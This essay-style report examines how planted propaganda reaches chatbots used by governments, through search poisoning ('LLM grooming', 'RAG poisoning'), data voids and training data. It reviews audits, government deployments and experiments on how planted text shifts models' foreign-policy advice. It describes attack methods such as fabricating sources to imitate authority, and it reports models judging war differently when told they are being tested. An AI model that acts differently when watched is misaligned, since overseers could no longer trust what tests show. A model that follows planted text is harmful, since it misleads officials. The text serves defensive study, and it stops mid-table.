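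The choice of subjects therefore helps explain why the Index's rates are high even when answers with caveats are excluded. Its question about Volnoye was neutral, but the search returned little except Russian state media. The only neutral question that Le Chat got wrong in English was also about an invented event, the German chancellor's supposed purchase of a Boeing 747 as a "doomsday plane". Le Chat cited a fake news site registered one day before it published the story.

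Google objected that the questions in NPR's experiment were "rare" and unlike normal use. Alyukov and colleagues similarly say of their own results that, for a chatbot to repeat a planted claim, a user has to ask a very specific question on a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards then have to fail. This is less reassuring for a foreign ministry than for the general public, because a ministry analyst may need to know which army holds a particular village or who died at a border post.

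### The search behind the chatbot

Chatbots that use closely related models can retrieve very different pages. Copilot, which runs on OpenAI's models, linked to Pravda sites in 28 of its 104 answers to Alyukov and colleagues, while ChatGPT never linked to them. The difference probably comes from how each product searches and selects sources. Location also mattered. Questions sent from Manchester brought up Russian state-controlled sources less often than the same questions sent from Bern.

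A chatbot that reads more propaganda is not necessarily more likely to repeat it as fact. In the Index's test, Claude read more Russian state-aligned and sanctioned sites, including TASS, RT and Sputnik, than Mistral did. But Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, compared with 20% for Mistral. State-aligned sources may still do some harm, since NPR found them more often in answers where Claude failed to debunk a claim than in those where it succeeded.

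NPR also compared chatbots with ordinary search engines. It counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the false story uncritically. This standard was lenient toward search engines, because a user might click on a bad link even when there is a good one below it. The chatbots still failed less often. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either, although Google's summaries debunked most of the claims and Bing's did not. An official who relies on such a summary may therefore be using a less reliable source than one who asks a chatbot.

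Other differences come from the models themselves. An Estonian benchmark tested 60 models with 75 questions about Russian propaganda. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that Anthropic's models ranked highest and Mistral's were in the bottom third. A Claude model scored the answers, which might have favoured Anthropic's models, though disinformation experts had checked its scoring. Mistral's low ranking fits the results from NewsGuard and the Index.

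The Demos audit included some models that few officials would be using in 2026, such as GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2. OpenAI replied that it had retired GPT-4.1 Mini, which had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral said its finished product adds further reasoning and context checks to the raw model that Demos tested. Test results also may not apply to the customised versions that some governments use, such as the offline one that the French armed forces ministry described to NewsGuard.

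The language of a question matters most when it changes which pages a search returns. In the ISD audit, Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers in Spanish and Italian and nine of 60 in French and German, a difference that could be chance. But in September 2026 tests reported in Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor*, searches returned Russian state or state-linked media for 14 of 98 answers in Russian and none of the 98 matching answers in English. Policy Genome cautions that these saved search results don't prove that the model used the pages. An earlier Policy Genome test, described by Euronews (2026), also found that the language of the question affected how likely propaganda was to appear.

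Chatbots may be more likely to repeat planted claims in small languages. Sadeghi cites tests by the Times of London and a Nordic research group in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. A subject can be well covered in English and still be a data void in one of these languages. Chatbots can partly make up for this by searching in several languages. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that a chatbot had found and summarised the only debunking of some false stories, which was in Turkish.

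### Asking the same question again

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, even within a single test. The Index asked Mistral Large eight times whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye. Some answers said there was no evidence of it, some reported the Russian claim with a warning, some reported it without comment and some stated it as fact. An official who asked once could have received any of these answers.

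Alyukov and colleagues ran four separate copies of each chatbot in each city and compared pairs of answers to the same question. The answers differed on whether the claim was true in 3% to 4% of pairs for ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok, and in 17% for Gemini. An earlier study co-written by Makhortykh found differences of up to 53% with older chatbots. Better models may explain part of the improvement, but the two studies also used different questions.

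The answers varied little partly because the chatbots rarely supported the claims. A chatbot that is almost always right will usually give matching answers. The Volnoye question was much harder, so it may better show what happens in a data void, though it is only one example. Random variation also makes small audits less reliable. An audit that asks each of 30 questions once could get a noticeably different score the next day, even if the web and the model stayed the same.

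Users can do a quick check by asking again. Caulfield recommends telling the chatbot to look at the evidence and sources a second time, and says the second answer is usually better. If the two answers conflict, an official knows that the point needs checking, but two matching answers may both rest on the same planted page.

### Deliberate manipulation or data voids?

NewsGuard and Demos describe the failures as evidence that somebody is manipulating AI systems. Sadeghi accepts that some false stories reach chatbots only because they have spread widely, but attributes others to deliberate "LLM grooming". Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, calls manipulation through search "RAG poisoning", after retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering with retrieved documents. On this account, an operator fabricates sources for AI systems to find and imitates the signals of authority that models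 rely on.

Demos bases its case partly on the design of the Foundation's websites. Miller reports that 98% of the audited pages let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. The models cited the Foundation's material through 437 different links, which made one source look like many.

The page settings are weak evidence of intent. *Haversack of RAG*, a hostile blog post by flyingpenguin, points out that a standard plugin for WordPress, a common program for building websites, produces the setting that Demos treats as a strong signal. Demos's own page about the report has the same setting. The post also objects that Demos didn't test whether the models found the stories by searching or learned them in training. The cited links make searching the likelier explanation for at least some answers, but they don't show what the models would have said without them. The post also treats an identical 16.6%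 in a NewsGuard test about Australia as a sign of faulty design, but this is less convincing because the match may be a coincidence.

Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain the results better than grooming does. If grooming had worked, they would expect Pravda links to appear in answers to all kinds of questions, but the links appeared almost entirely in answers about obscure claims. They also note that the Pravda network copies pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, whereas they think an operator trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects.

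That argument doesn't rule out manipulation. Even a successful campaign would show up first on obscure subjects, where planted pages have little competition, so the pattern that Alyukov and colleagues found fits both explanations. A network that copies everything will also fill some data voids without looking for them. Their evidence on well-covered subjects comes from only three questions, and they acknowledge that they can't entirely rule out a campaign aimed at particular searches.

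Data voids also explain the Pravda links better than they explain the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but it never linked to a Pravda site. It may have relied on other poor sources or made a mistake. Alyukov and colleagues think it unlikely that the chatbots invented the false claims, partly because several made the same errors, but they did not test this.

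The data-void and manipulation explanations are compatible, since a data void explains why a planted page reaches an answer, while manipulation concerns who planted it and why. In *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, NewsGuard's own co-chief executive, Crovitz, also blames data voids for chatbots' errors.

A propagandist can also create the void by inventing a subject that no reliable source has covered and then supplying the only account of it. After a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, Russian state media reported that it had killed a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen. Denmark's military said that no such instructor existed. Until then, online mentions of the name had referred to an obscure 19th-century immigrant to the United States, so a search for the instructor found only the false story. Meta's chatbot and You.com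 both repeated it. Germain did the same with an invented hot-dog championship.

The disagreement still affects how alarmed to be. Alyukov and colleagues warn that exaggerating Russian influence can reduce trust in reliable media and help propagandists justify their budgets. If most planted claims appear only when somebody asks an obscure question, a headline rate of 33% or 70% will mislead people who assume it applies to ordinary use. But the risk is real for people whose work consists of asking such questions, whether or not the operator was targeting chatbots.

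### Changing only the sources

Most of these audits can't show how much a planted page changed an answer, because they have no comparison with the page removed. The Index ran a small trial that excluded known sites from Claude's searches. Claude still agreed with the claims about as often, possibly because other pages carried the same stories.

Li and colleagues made a more systematic comparison using WorldStateMedia, their collection of state media articles. They asked 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, in English and in the languages of the countries that claim them. For example, they asked a model in Russian, Ukrainian and English which country Crimea belongs to. They gave the model either nothing to read, Wikipedia, articles from the state media of the country whose language the question was in, or a pool of state media articles from all the claimants. They ran each state media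 test with articles in English, which are aimed at foreigners, and with articles in national languages.

Li and colleagues compared answers in the language of the country that controls a territory with answers in the other claimants' languages. They measured bias as the gap in how often the two groups matched Wikipedia's account of who controls it. The gap grew sharply when the models read only one country's English-language state media. It exceeded 100% for two of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R, meaning that one group of answers matched Wikipedia at least twice as often as the other. Articles in national languages had less effect. The researchers could not tell whether the English articles were more slanted or the models were more easily influenced in English.

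Giving the models articles from all the claimants made their answers more consistent across languages, but those answers matched Wikipedia least often. Across 16 combinations of model and source, state media reduced agreement with Wikipedia in eight, made no clear difference in six and increased it in two. Retrieving Wikipedia increased agreement in seven of eight cases, though this comparison favours Wikipedia because the answers were also scored against it.

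A pool of sources can also contain far more articles from one side than another. In the part of the collection that Li and colleagues used for a case study, outlets controlled by Russia had 215,984 articles in English and those controlled by Ukraine had 4,066. On most subjects related to Crimea, Russian outlets supplied at least 95% of the factual statements in English. A search that ranked these articles only by how closely they matched the question would probably return mostly Russian ones, even if nobody had planted a false story.

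The experiment probably overstates the effect on current chatbots. The four models, including GPT-4o, were old, and the tests with state media gave them no independent news. A real search on Crimea would also return news agency reports, encyclopedia entries and court rulings. But for a small territory that only the rival governments write about, the search results could look much like those in the experiment. The test is closer to a foreign ministry's work than most of the audits are, because it measures a judgement about a contested question instead of counting how often chatbots repeat invented events.

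## Which governments take advice from these models, and in what form?

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest, with an AI system that makes recommendations to its cabinet. Elsewhere, a few leaders and their staff have described using chatbots, and many officials have access to models for routine paperwork. Governments disclose much less about whether models inform decisions in a crisis.

| Government | Model | Users | Reported task | Drafting or advice |
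|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden (2025) | ChatGPT | Prime minister Ulf Kristersson | Brainstorming and second opinions | Advice |
| Singapore | Claude | Foreign minister Vivian Balakrishnan | Briefs, speeches, parliamentary answers | Mostly drafting |
| United Kingdom | ChatGPT | An aide to prime minister Andy Burnham | Feedback on a speech | Drafting |
| United Arab Emirates | Not disclosed | The cabinet | Impact assessments and recommendations | Advice |
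| United States | Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok | 1.7 million defence staff | Unclassified, mostly routine work | Mostly drafting and summarising |
| France | Customised version of Mistral's Le Chat Enterprise | Armed forces ministry staff | Staff work, data analysis, support for operational decisions | Unclear |

### Leaders and their staff

Kristersson told Swedish media that he used ChatGPT to brainstorm and to get a "second opinion" on how to run the country, as Min reported in *Sweden’s prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?* (2025). After critics objected, a spokesperson said that no sensitive information went into the chatbot, according to UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*. Withholding sensitive information does not protect against planted text, because a question with no secrets in it, such as what happened at Kessen, can still bring back a false article.

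Balakrishnan gave a much fuller account in a May 2026 talk, which the foreign ministry published as *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Speech at AI Engineer Singapore*. He described an assistant he had put together from existing software. It runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small and cheap computer, and he talks to it through WhatsApp. He was visiting 12 countries that month and wanted quick facts about their economies, histories and leading people. He also uses the assistant to draft briefs, speeches and answers to parliamentary questions, and Claude generated the talk itself.

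The assistant's memory holds material that Balakrishnan selects, including transcripts of his speeches. He puts in only published material, so that a hacker would get little more than his phone number and some summaries of foreign policy. Choosing the documents himself also makes it harder for a planted page to enter the memory. But in a post quoted by Inshorts' *Singapore minister builds AI 'second brain' for diplomat*, he said that the assistant also researches topics and provides daily updates. The updates must draw on newer material, and if the assistant gets that from the web, text from a planted page could end up in a brief.

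This example also shows why drafting is not always safer than advice. A brief on a border dispute may recommend nothing, but the minister may still repeat its facts when meeting one of the two governments involved.

The British case is minor. In November 2026 a train passenger photographed one of Burnham's aides using ChatGPT on a speech, according to New Vision's *UK govt says PM's speeches are mostly all his own work* (2026). The aide reportedly asked how to make the draft more "emotive", and none of the suggestions reached the final version. A chatbot is unlikely to search the web for a request like that, so a planted news story would hardly affect the answer.

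### The UAE cabinet's AI adviser

In June 2025 the UAE announced that its National Artificial Intelligence System would be an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026 and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and government companies. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*, it would analyse decisions in real time and give technical advice. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* now describes the system as a member of those boards.

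On 2 September 2026 the UAE cabinet approved a more specific tool, the Cabinet AI Advisor. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* describes 32 specialised AI advisers that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject before the cabinet, compare the subject with practice in other countries, and make recommendations. The technology site tbreak reports that the system also links new subjects to past cabinet decisions. The official announcement does not explain how the new tool relates to the National Artificial Intelligence System.

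At the same meeting, the cabinet approved a way of issuing its decisions with support from the new adviser. This could go beyond advice, but the announcement mentions only a "governed framework" and doesn't specify which decisions it covers or who has the final say. It also includes no example of a recommendation, so outsiders can't tell whether the adviser has influenced any policy.

The recommendations come from "an approved set of inputs and sources". Unlike the Swedish precaution, this limits what reaches the model, but how much it helps depends on what is on the list. The list probably includes some foreign material, because the adviser compares proposals with "global best practice". If it includes papers from research institutes, somebody has to check that the institutes are real and that their summaries are accurate. The list also doesn't affect what the underlying model learned in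 training.

The announcement does not name that model. Several companies work for other parts of the UAE government, but this doesn't show that the cabinet uses their models. In November 2026 the government named 17 partners for FedAI, a platform on which federal bodies can build and run AI systems, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, IBM and Oracle (Wamda, *Arabic.AI joins UAE government's FedAI ecosystem as founding partner*, 2026). Another partner, Arabic.AI, has its own Arabic-language models. The government wants to run at least 90% of its agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) on secure government infrastructure (Gokulan, *UAE's next AI leap*, 2026). The emirate of Abu Dhabi also has agreements with OpenAI, but The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) describes them as covering public services and schools, not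 advice to ministers.

### The US military and other large contracts

The Pentagon's platform, GenAI.mil, has far more users than any other system in the table. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that it had 1.7 million users by the end of August 2026, when the department added ChatGPT and Grok. The versions on the platform can handle sensitive but unclassified information.

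Most users do not seem to rely on it heavily. In May, the Pentagon reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine (2026). That is about 44 prompts per user over more than five months, or roughly two a week, although people who joined late had less time to use it.

The reported work is mostly clerical. A person familiar with uses at OpenAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the vast majority of military work is unclassified and involves routine documents in areas such as personnel, logistics and contracting. DefenseScoop (2026) likewise describes the platform as meant to reduce drudge work. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* suggests that staff may also use the models for advice, as they can now get "a first, second and third opinion", but it's unclear on what subjects.

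Contracts and announcements are a poor guide to actual use, and at the Pentagon they would have overstated the use of both ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February that ChatGPT was being added to the Pentagon's AI platform, but staff did not get access until 31 August. Anthropic also won a Pentagon contract, but Claude is not on the platform. The company fell out with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and surveillance, and in February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology.

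Mistral also works with Singapore's military and the governments of Greece and Luxembourg, according to a Forbes article that Blachez cites in NewsGuard's audit of Le Chat. The audit does not describe the work. Singapore's foreign minister uses Claude, so the country's officials may be consulting models from different companies.

### How planted text could reach each kind of tool

Some officials use a public chatbot that searches the web, others use a government account that searches official documents, and others use a customised model on a closed network. All three retain what the model learned in training, but they differ in how easily a newly published page can reach them.

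Planted text can reach users of a public chatbot, such as ChatGPT, which Burnham's aide and Kristersson used, by both routes. The risk from search depends on the question. An official who asks who attacked the guard post at Kessen is much more exposed than one who asks for help making a speech livelier.

A government account that searches only official documents is harder to influence with text planted on the web. For example, the UAE has a separate AI system for drafting laws, which Dubai Media Office says is based on a national database of legislation. A propagandist can't add a page to that database by publishing it online. The cabinet's adviser may work similarly, depending on its approved sources.

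Many government accounts can search the web as well as official documents. CDO Magazine lists "secure web grounding" and deep research among GenAI.mil's features, so its users can draw on web pages as well as their own files. "Secure" may mean only that the department's data stay protected during searches, and it doesn't show that anyone has checked the pages for planted claims. When a question uses this feature, planted text can reach GenAI.mil by the same two routes as it reaches a public chatbot.

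Official files can also contain planted claims. GenAI.mil users had uploaded more than 6.9 million documents by May. If an embassy's press summary repeats the story about the three dead guards, and an official uploads the summary, the model will find the claim in a government document. The official may trust the claim more than if it had come from the original website, even though nobody has verified it.

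A customised model on a closed network can't fetch the Kessen article, however high the article ranks in search results. But the model could have learned older claims about Norvia in training, and staff could upload a file that repeats the article's claim. The model also can't look up corrections, so if the ministry rarely replaces it, it could keep repeating a false claim from training after newer public models have been trained on the correction.

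### The French armed forces

The French armed forces ministry had its own AI platform before its current agreement with Mistral. The ministry's *Le ministère des Armées se dote d’une plateforme d’IA générative multiservices* (2025) says all civilian and military staff have had access to the platform, GenIAl.intradef, since early 2025. It runs on computers on the ministry's internal network, Intradef, according to Bibliothèque des initiatives' *GenIAl.intradef*.

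The Mistral agreement took effect in December 2025 and runs for three years, according to the defence news site Army Recognition, which expects it to speed up data analysis, staff work and operational decision-making. Marchandon (2026), in *France’s armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*, reports that the agreement also covers affiliated bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission and that the software will run on France's own infrastructure. Some of the cooperation has little to do with chatbots, such as the research on robotics, automation and embedded systems listed in Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026).

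NewsGuard audited the free version of Mistral's Le Chat, which failed half the time in English, and noted that the French armed forces also use Mistral. The armed forces ministry told NewsGuard that its staff would use a customised version of Le Chat Enterprise, Mistral's paid product, with no internet access. NewsGuard summarised this as a "completely different" tool.

Planted web pages affect the public Le Chat and the ministry's version very differently. When NewsGuard asked a leading question about an invented typhus outbreak on the aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle, the public Le Chat repeated the story and cited a Pravda site. The ministry's version can't open that site. All ten claims in the audit spread in March 2026, so if the ministry's model finished training before then, its training data doesn't include them. The audit's 50% failure rate is therefore almost no evidence of how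 often the ministry's tool would repeat those stories unprompted.

But a model doesn't need the web to accept a false assumption in a question. NewsGuard asked Le Chat which Iranian force had struck an Israeli military satellite centre, and Le Chat said it was either Iran's Revolutionary Guards or Hezbollah. The question was wrong about both the attacker and the target, since Hezbollah had hit a civilian facility that belonged to a Luxembourg company. An offline model might also accept the premise and invent an answer, particularly if it has no information about the event. The audit is a reason to test the ministry's tool for this weakness, but it can't show whether the tool has it, because the ministry may use a different underlying model and customisation may have changed how it responds.

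The Estonian test of 60 models is more relevant to what an offline model could have learned in training. It covered older Russian claims, for instance that NATO broke a promise not to expand eastward and that Russia was legitimately evacuating Ukrainian children. These claims circulated for years, so they could be in the training data of almost any current model. *New report raises concerns over Russian propaganda* (Desmarais) reports that all four Mistral models in the test scored below 40% for recognising Kremlin talking points.

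Even so, that result doesn't transfer directly to the French tool. Desmarais does not say whether the models could search the web during the test. At least 12 of Mistral's answers referred to sanctioned sources such as RT, but the model could have found these through search or learned of them in training. It is also not public whether the ministry uses any of the four models. The article names the Pravda network as the likely cause of Mistral's slant, but neither the Estonian scores nor NewsGuard's can confirm this, because a low score could equally come from other Russian material in the training data or from weak post-training.

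The ministry has not said what "customised" means in this case. Mistral AI's options for governments range from a chatbot adapted to their policies to a large model trained on their own laws, records and institutional data. Training on French military documents would teach a model more about the armed forces, but Tian and Rizoiu's experiment with false capitals suggests it wouldn't necessarily remove false claims on other subjects.

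Internal files may help more than customisation. The navy's own medical reports would settle whether the supposed typhus outbreak happened, so a tool that could search them would have better information than any public chatbot. For an event abroad, such as the fire at Kessen, the ministry might have only press summaries and reports from other governments. The closed network's reliability would then depend on how well people chose those files.

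The ministry or Mistral could measure the remaining risk by testing the customised tool on old and new false claims, with and without internal documents. Outsiders can't run that test, and the ministry has published no results.

### What governments have not disclosed

The largest gap concerns war and other crises. A description of the French deal mentions "operational decision-making", which could mean anything from summarising reports to comparing plans of attack, and the public descriptions don't specify which. In the United States, GenAI.mil covers unclassified work, while the most sensitive analysis is done on classified networks. AI Brief's *Pentagon AI platform reaches 1.3M users and hundreds of thousands of agents* (2026), a short item from a news aggregator, reports that the Pentagon is expanding agreements with OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and other companies to supply models for those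 networks. It does not say what commanders or political leaders ask the models, or whether an answer has ever affected a decision to use force.

Basic details of even everyday use are not public, including Kristersson's prompts and the sources that the UAE cabinet has approved. Outsiders would need the exact model, the search settings and a sample of questions to estimate how often planted text reaches a government's officials.

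The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. Balakrishnan, an enthusiast, chose to explain his system to engineers, and the British case became public only because a stranger on a train took a photograph. An official who pastes a question into a public chatbot on a personal phone leaves no contract or press release, and may be more exposed to planted pages than colleagues who use the ministry's own tool.

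## Would slanted material change a recommendation, and would officials notice?

The foreign-policy advice that models give depends on the facts and wording they receive, so planted text that altered either could change the advice. But no one appears to have published an experiment that involved planting text and measuring its effect on such advice. Officials can catch a false report if they have their own sources and time to check, though it isn't known how often they do. The best experiments on wrong AI advice tested military cadets and members of the public.

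### How much does the advice vary anyway?

To detect an effect of planted text, researchers first need to know how much a model's advice varies without it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has studied this twice with the company Scale AI. The first study, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), tested seven models on what a named country should do in 400 expert-written scenarios. In one scenario, a country that considers a border treaty unfair can accept it or send troops to occupy the disputed area.

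The advice depended on both the model and the country. When the choice was whether to use force, three of the models recommended force to the United States and the United Kingdom more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were less likely to recommend escalation than Qwen2 72B or the smaller of two Llama models. All seven models date from 2024, so these rankings are weak evidence about current products.

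The second study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), covered nuclear policy and used newer models. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios, varying the country and the wording and asking each version five times. In crisis scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers chose threats. The average share was 31% when models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since states have different nuclear doctrines.

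Models also gave inconsistent answers to the same prompt. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43% of the crisis prompts, and for 24%, some runs chose a nuclear option while others did not. A ministry that asked a question before and after a planted article appeared could therefore get two different recommendations for reasons unrelated to the article. An experiment on planted text would need to run each question many times to separate the text's effect from this variation.

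### Wording and framing

Framing sentences had a smaller effect than the choice of country. One version of the nuclear scenarios added sentences describing a threat to the state's survival and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. DeepSeek then chose nuclear options 8.3 percentage points more often, GPT 4.2 points and GLM 4.1 points. The other five models showed no significant change. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) also found a limited effect. Models took more risks when a geopolitical problem was described in terms of losses, but in the English-language scenarios they chose to escalate in only one of more than 700 decisions.

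Politically loaded words can also change a model's position. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on pairs of questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the term reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. The loaded words were in the user's question, not in a page the model had retrieved, and the topics were political controversies in three English-speaking countries. But an official who has read a slanted article may borrow its vocabulary and ask how to respond to "Norvian aggression". The article can then influence the answer even if the chatbot never finds it.

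Choosing a more capable model may not solve this. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested how 14 leading models analysed data when the request pushed them towards a particular conclusion. The models that were most accurate on neutral requests were often the most likely to change their conclusions under this pressure. An official who asks for evidence that Norvia is preparing an attack may therefore get a worse analysis from a model that scores very well on ordinary tests.

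### When the supplied facts change

Planted text can also change what a model treats as fact. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested how much forecasts affect decisions about war. The prompt asked each of 20 models to act as a national leader and gave it five forecasts, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, each marked high or low. The model then rated from 0 to 100 how willing it was to start the war.

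The average rating was only 21, but the forecasts made a large difference. A high chance of success raised the rating by 1.14 standard deviations, a measure of how much each model's ratings varied across the scenarios. High civilian casualties lowered it by 0.81. In an earlier experiment, *The Prompt War* (2025), the chance of victory and domestic support also mattered more than harms such as deaths or international condemnation, about twice as much.

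A false article could change such a forecast. If planted reports described Norvia's army as close to collapse, a model advising Sudria might rate Sudria's chance of winning a war as high. But Chupilkin presented the forecasts as the work of analysts and gave the models nothing that contradicted them. A model that finds one doubtful article among several reliable ones may not change its forecast.

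Models did badly with conflicting reports in a test of battlefield decisions. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for plans in 136 anonymised scenarios drawn from real conflicts. They then replaced some of the facts with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. With 40% replaced, Claude Opus 4.6's score for decision quality fell from 0.84 to 0.48 out of 1. When they removed 40% of the information instead, the score fell only to 0.74. The models tended to ignore the conflict and follow one account without weighing which source was more credible.

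One planted article would normally supply much less than 40% of the facts. And the *WARBENCH* score measures how good a plan is, not whom it favours. A state that plants text usually wants a particular decision, and worse advice won't necessarily produce it.

Some research tools search in many steps and then write a long report, which is closer to how an official might prepare a memo. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, wrote documents that supported false conclusions and tested whether such tools, including Gemini Deep Research, would adopt those conclusions. Some reports did, although other models consistently classified the documents as misleading when asked to check them. A model that can recognise a misleading document may therefore still rely on it during a long task.

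### Has anyone tested planted text on policy advice?

Some of these experiments show that a changed fact alters a judgement about war, and others show that planted documents can alter a report. Apparently none has planted text in a model's training data or search results and then measured whether foreign-policy recommendations changed. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reports a similar gap in intelligence work, where none of the systems it reviewed had been tested against fake threat reports or sources contaminated with misinformation.

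The closest experiment is by Tian and Rizoiu, who trained models on false capital cities and used the models' answers to choose a city. For policy advice, their results suggest that checking a model's facts may not reveal a changed decision. In one small model, 63 choices changed from the true capital to the planted one, but for 26 of them the model still preferred the true capital when asked directly.

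Second, planted text can disrupt a decision without steering it. Training on false capitals made one Google model choose the planted city 10.3 percentage points more often, but its accuracy fell by 26.4 points, so in most of the additional errors it chose a different wrong city. A campaign against Norvia might make advice about the border less reliable without making it consistently hostile to Norvia.

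Anyone who runs the missing experiment should also avoid telling the model that it is a test, because advice given in an obvious test may differ from the advice that a ministry receives. When Chupilkin added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", the average willingness to start a war fell by 13 points, and it fell in all 20 models. In nine models, civilian casualties also replaced the chance of success as the factor given the most weight.

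### How often do people follow wrong AI advice?

A changed recommendation affects policy only if somebody accepts it. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) argues that biased models can affect people's political choices. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) tested models that had been given a moral slant, one stressing duties and rules and another stressing consequences. The slant changed participants' moral inclinations, and through them their views on policies such as abortion and assisted dying. The effect on policy views is a statistical estimate of an indirect influence, so it is less certain than a direct comparison, but it suggests that a model can change those views without stating a false fact.

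The best evidence on future government staff comes from the US military academy at West Point. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave 236 cadets a task that Horowitz and Kahn had given to 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Participants had ten seconds or less to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They could then change their answer after seeing a recommendation described as coming from an AI or a human analyst. Some of the recommendations were wrong.

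The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI was wrong in those rounds, the estimated chance of switching to its answer was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. The paper's lower rates of 3.9% and 9% are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right.

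Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer if the adviser was described as extensively tested rather than still in training. The description made almost no difference to the comparison group. Cadets may therefore be good at using information about a source's reliability, but they can use it only if they receive it.

These results are encouraging for governments, though the task was much easier to check than a border report. A cadet could compare a wing with a picture, while an official reading about Kessen may have no reliable account to compare with the chatbot's. The two surveys also took place three years apart, and Kahn and colleagues can't show that military training caused the difference.

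People check less when checking is harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises reviews covering aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people skip checks more often when they have a lot to attend to.

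People may also accept part of an error without adopting the whole recommendation. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants made a forecast about a municipal task, received numerical advice and then revised their forecast. When two AI sources advised them, their first forecast made up only about a third of the weight in their final one. An error that raised both recommendations by 30 would therefore raise the final forecast by about 20.

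None of these studies tested serving diplomats or intelligence analysts with planted claims from a chatbot. The error rate in a foreign ministry could be lower than in these experiments because its staff are experts, or higher because their questions are harder to check.

### Are governments better protected than the public?

Governments have three advantages over someone using a chatbot at home. They may have embassy reports, intercepted messages or satellite images that contradict a planted claim. Their agencies often disagree and have reasons to look for faults in one another's work. They also employ analysts trained to ask where a claim came from, and the West Point results are some evidence that training helps.

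Each of these advantages has conditions. Classified sources help only if an agency covers the subject and somebody consults that agency before the decision. A large power may have recent images of a distant border, while a small state may have one diplomat responsible for the whole region. Rival agencies help only if their information is independent. If two ministries ask chatbots about Kessen and both get the same planted page, their agreement looks like confirmation. Analysts trained to judge sources can use that training only if they know where the information came from.

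Ministries can lose that information when they write memos. A junior official with an hour to prepare a draft may rely on a chatbot's summary instead of reading the linked pages. Somebody may then cut the source to save space, as the head of unit did with the memo about the three dead guards. As the memo moves up to officials with more authority to decide, they see less of the evidence. A senior official with long experience of the region may still find a claim implausible, but a good fabrication will fit what such officials already expect.

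Governments with good intelligence are probably better protected against false reports of large, visible events. That protection is much weaker for obscure events and for governments that depend on public sources, and it disappears if officials consider a routine brief too minor to check.

### One false report, with and without its source

Officials could realistically ask a model for advice about troop movements. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that the US military's European Command could give a model data on Russian troop movements and ask for ways to deter an attack. In the invented case of Kessen, suppose that a week after the fire, a planted website falsely reports that two Norvian brigades have moved to within 20 kilometres of the crossing. The official working on Norvia's arms licence asks a chatbot about the border, and the chatbot repeats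 the claim with a link. When the official asks what to do about the licence, the chatbot recommends suspending it.

The official could write in the memo, "A chatbot search found a report, on an unfamiliar website, that two Norvian brigades have moved towards Kessen. The embassy has not confirmed it." Or the official could write, "Two Norvian brigades have moved towards Kessen. We recommend suspending the licence."

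| Reader | If the memo includes the source | If the memo omits the source |
|---|---|---|
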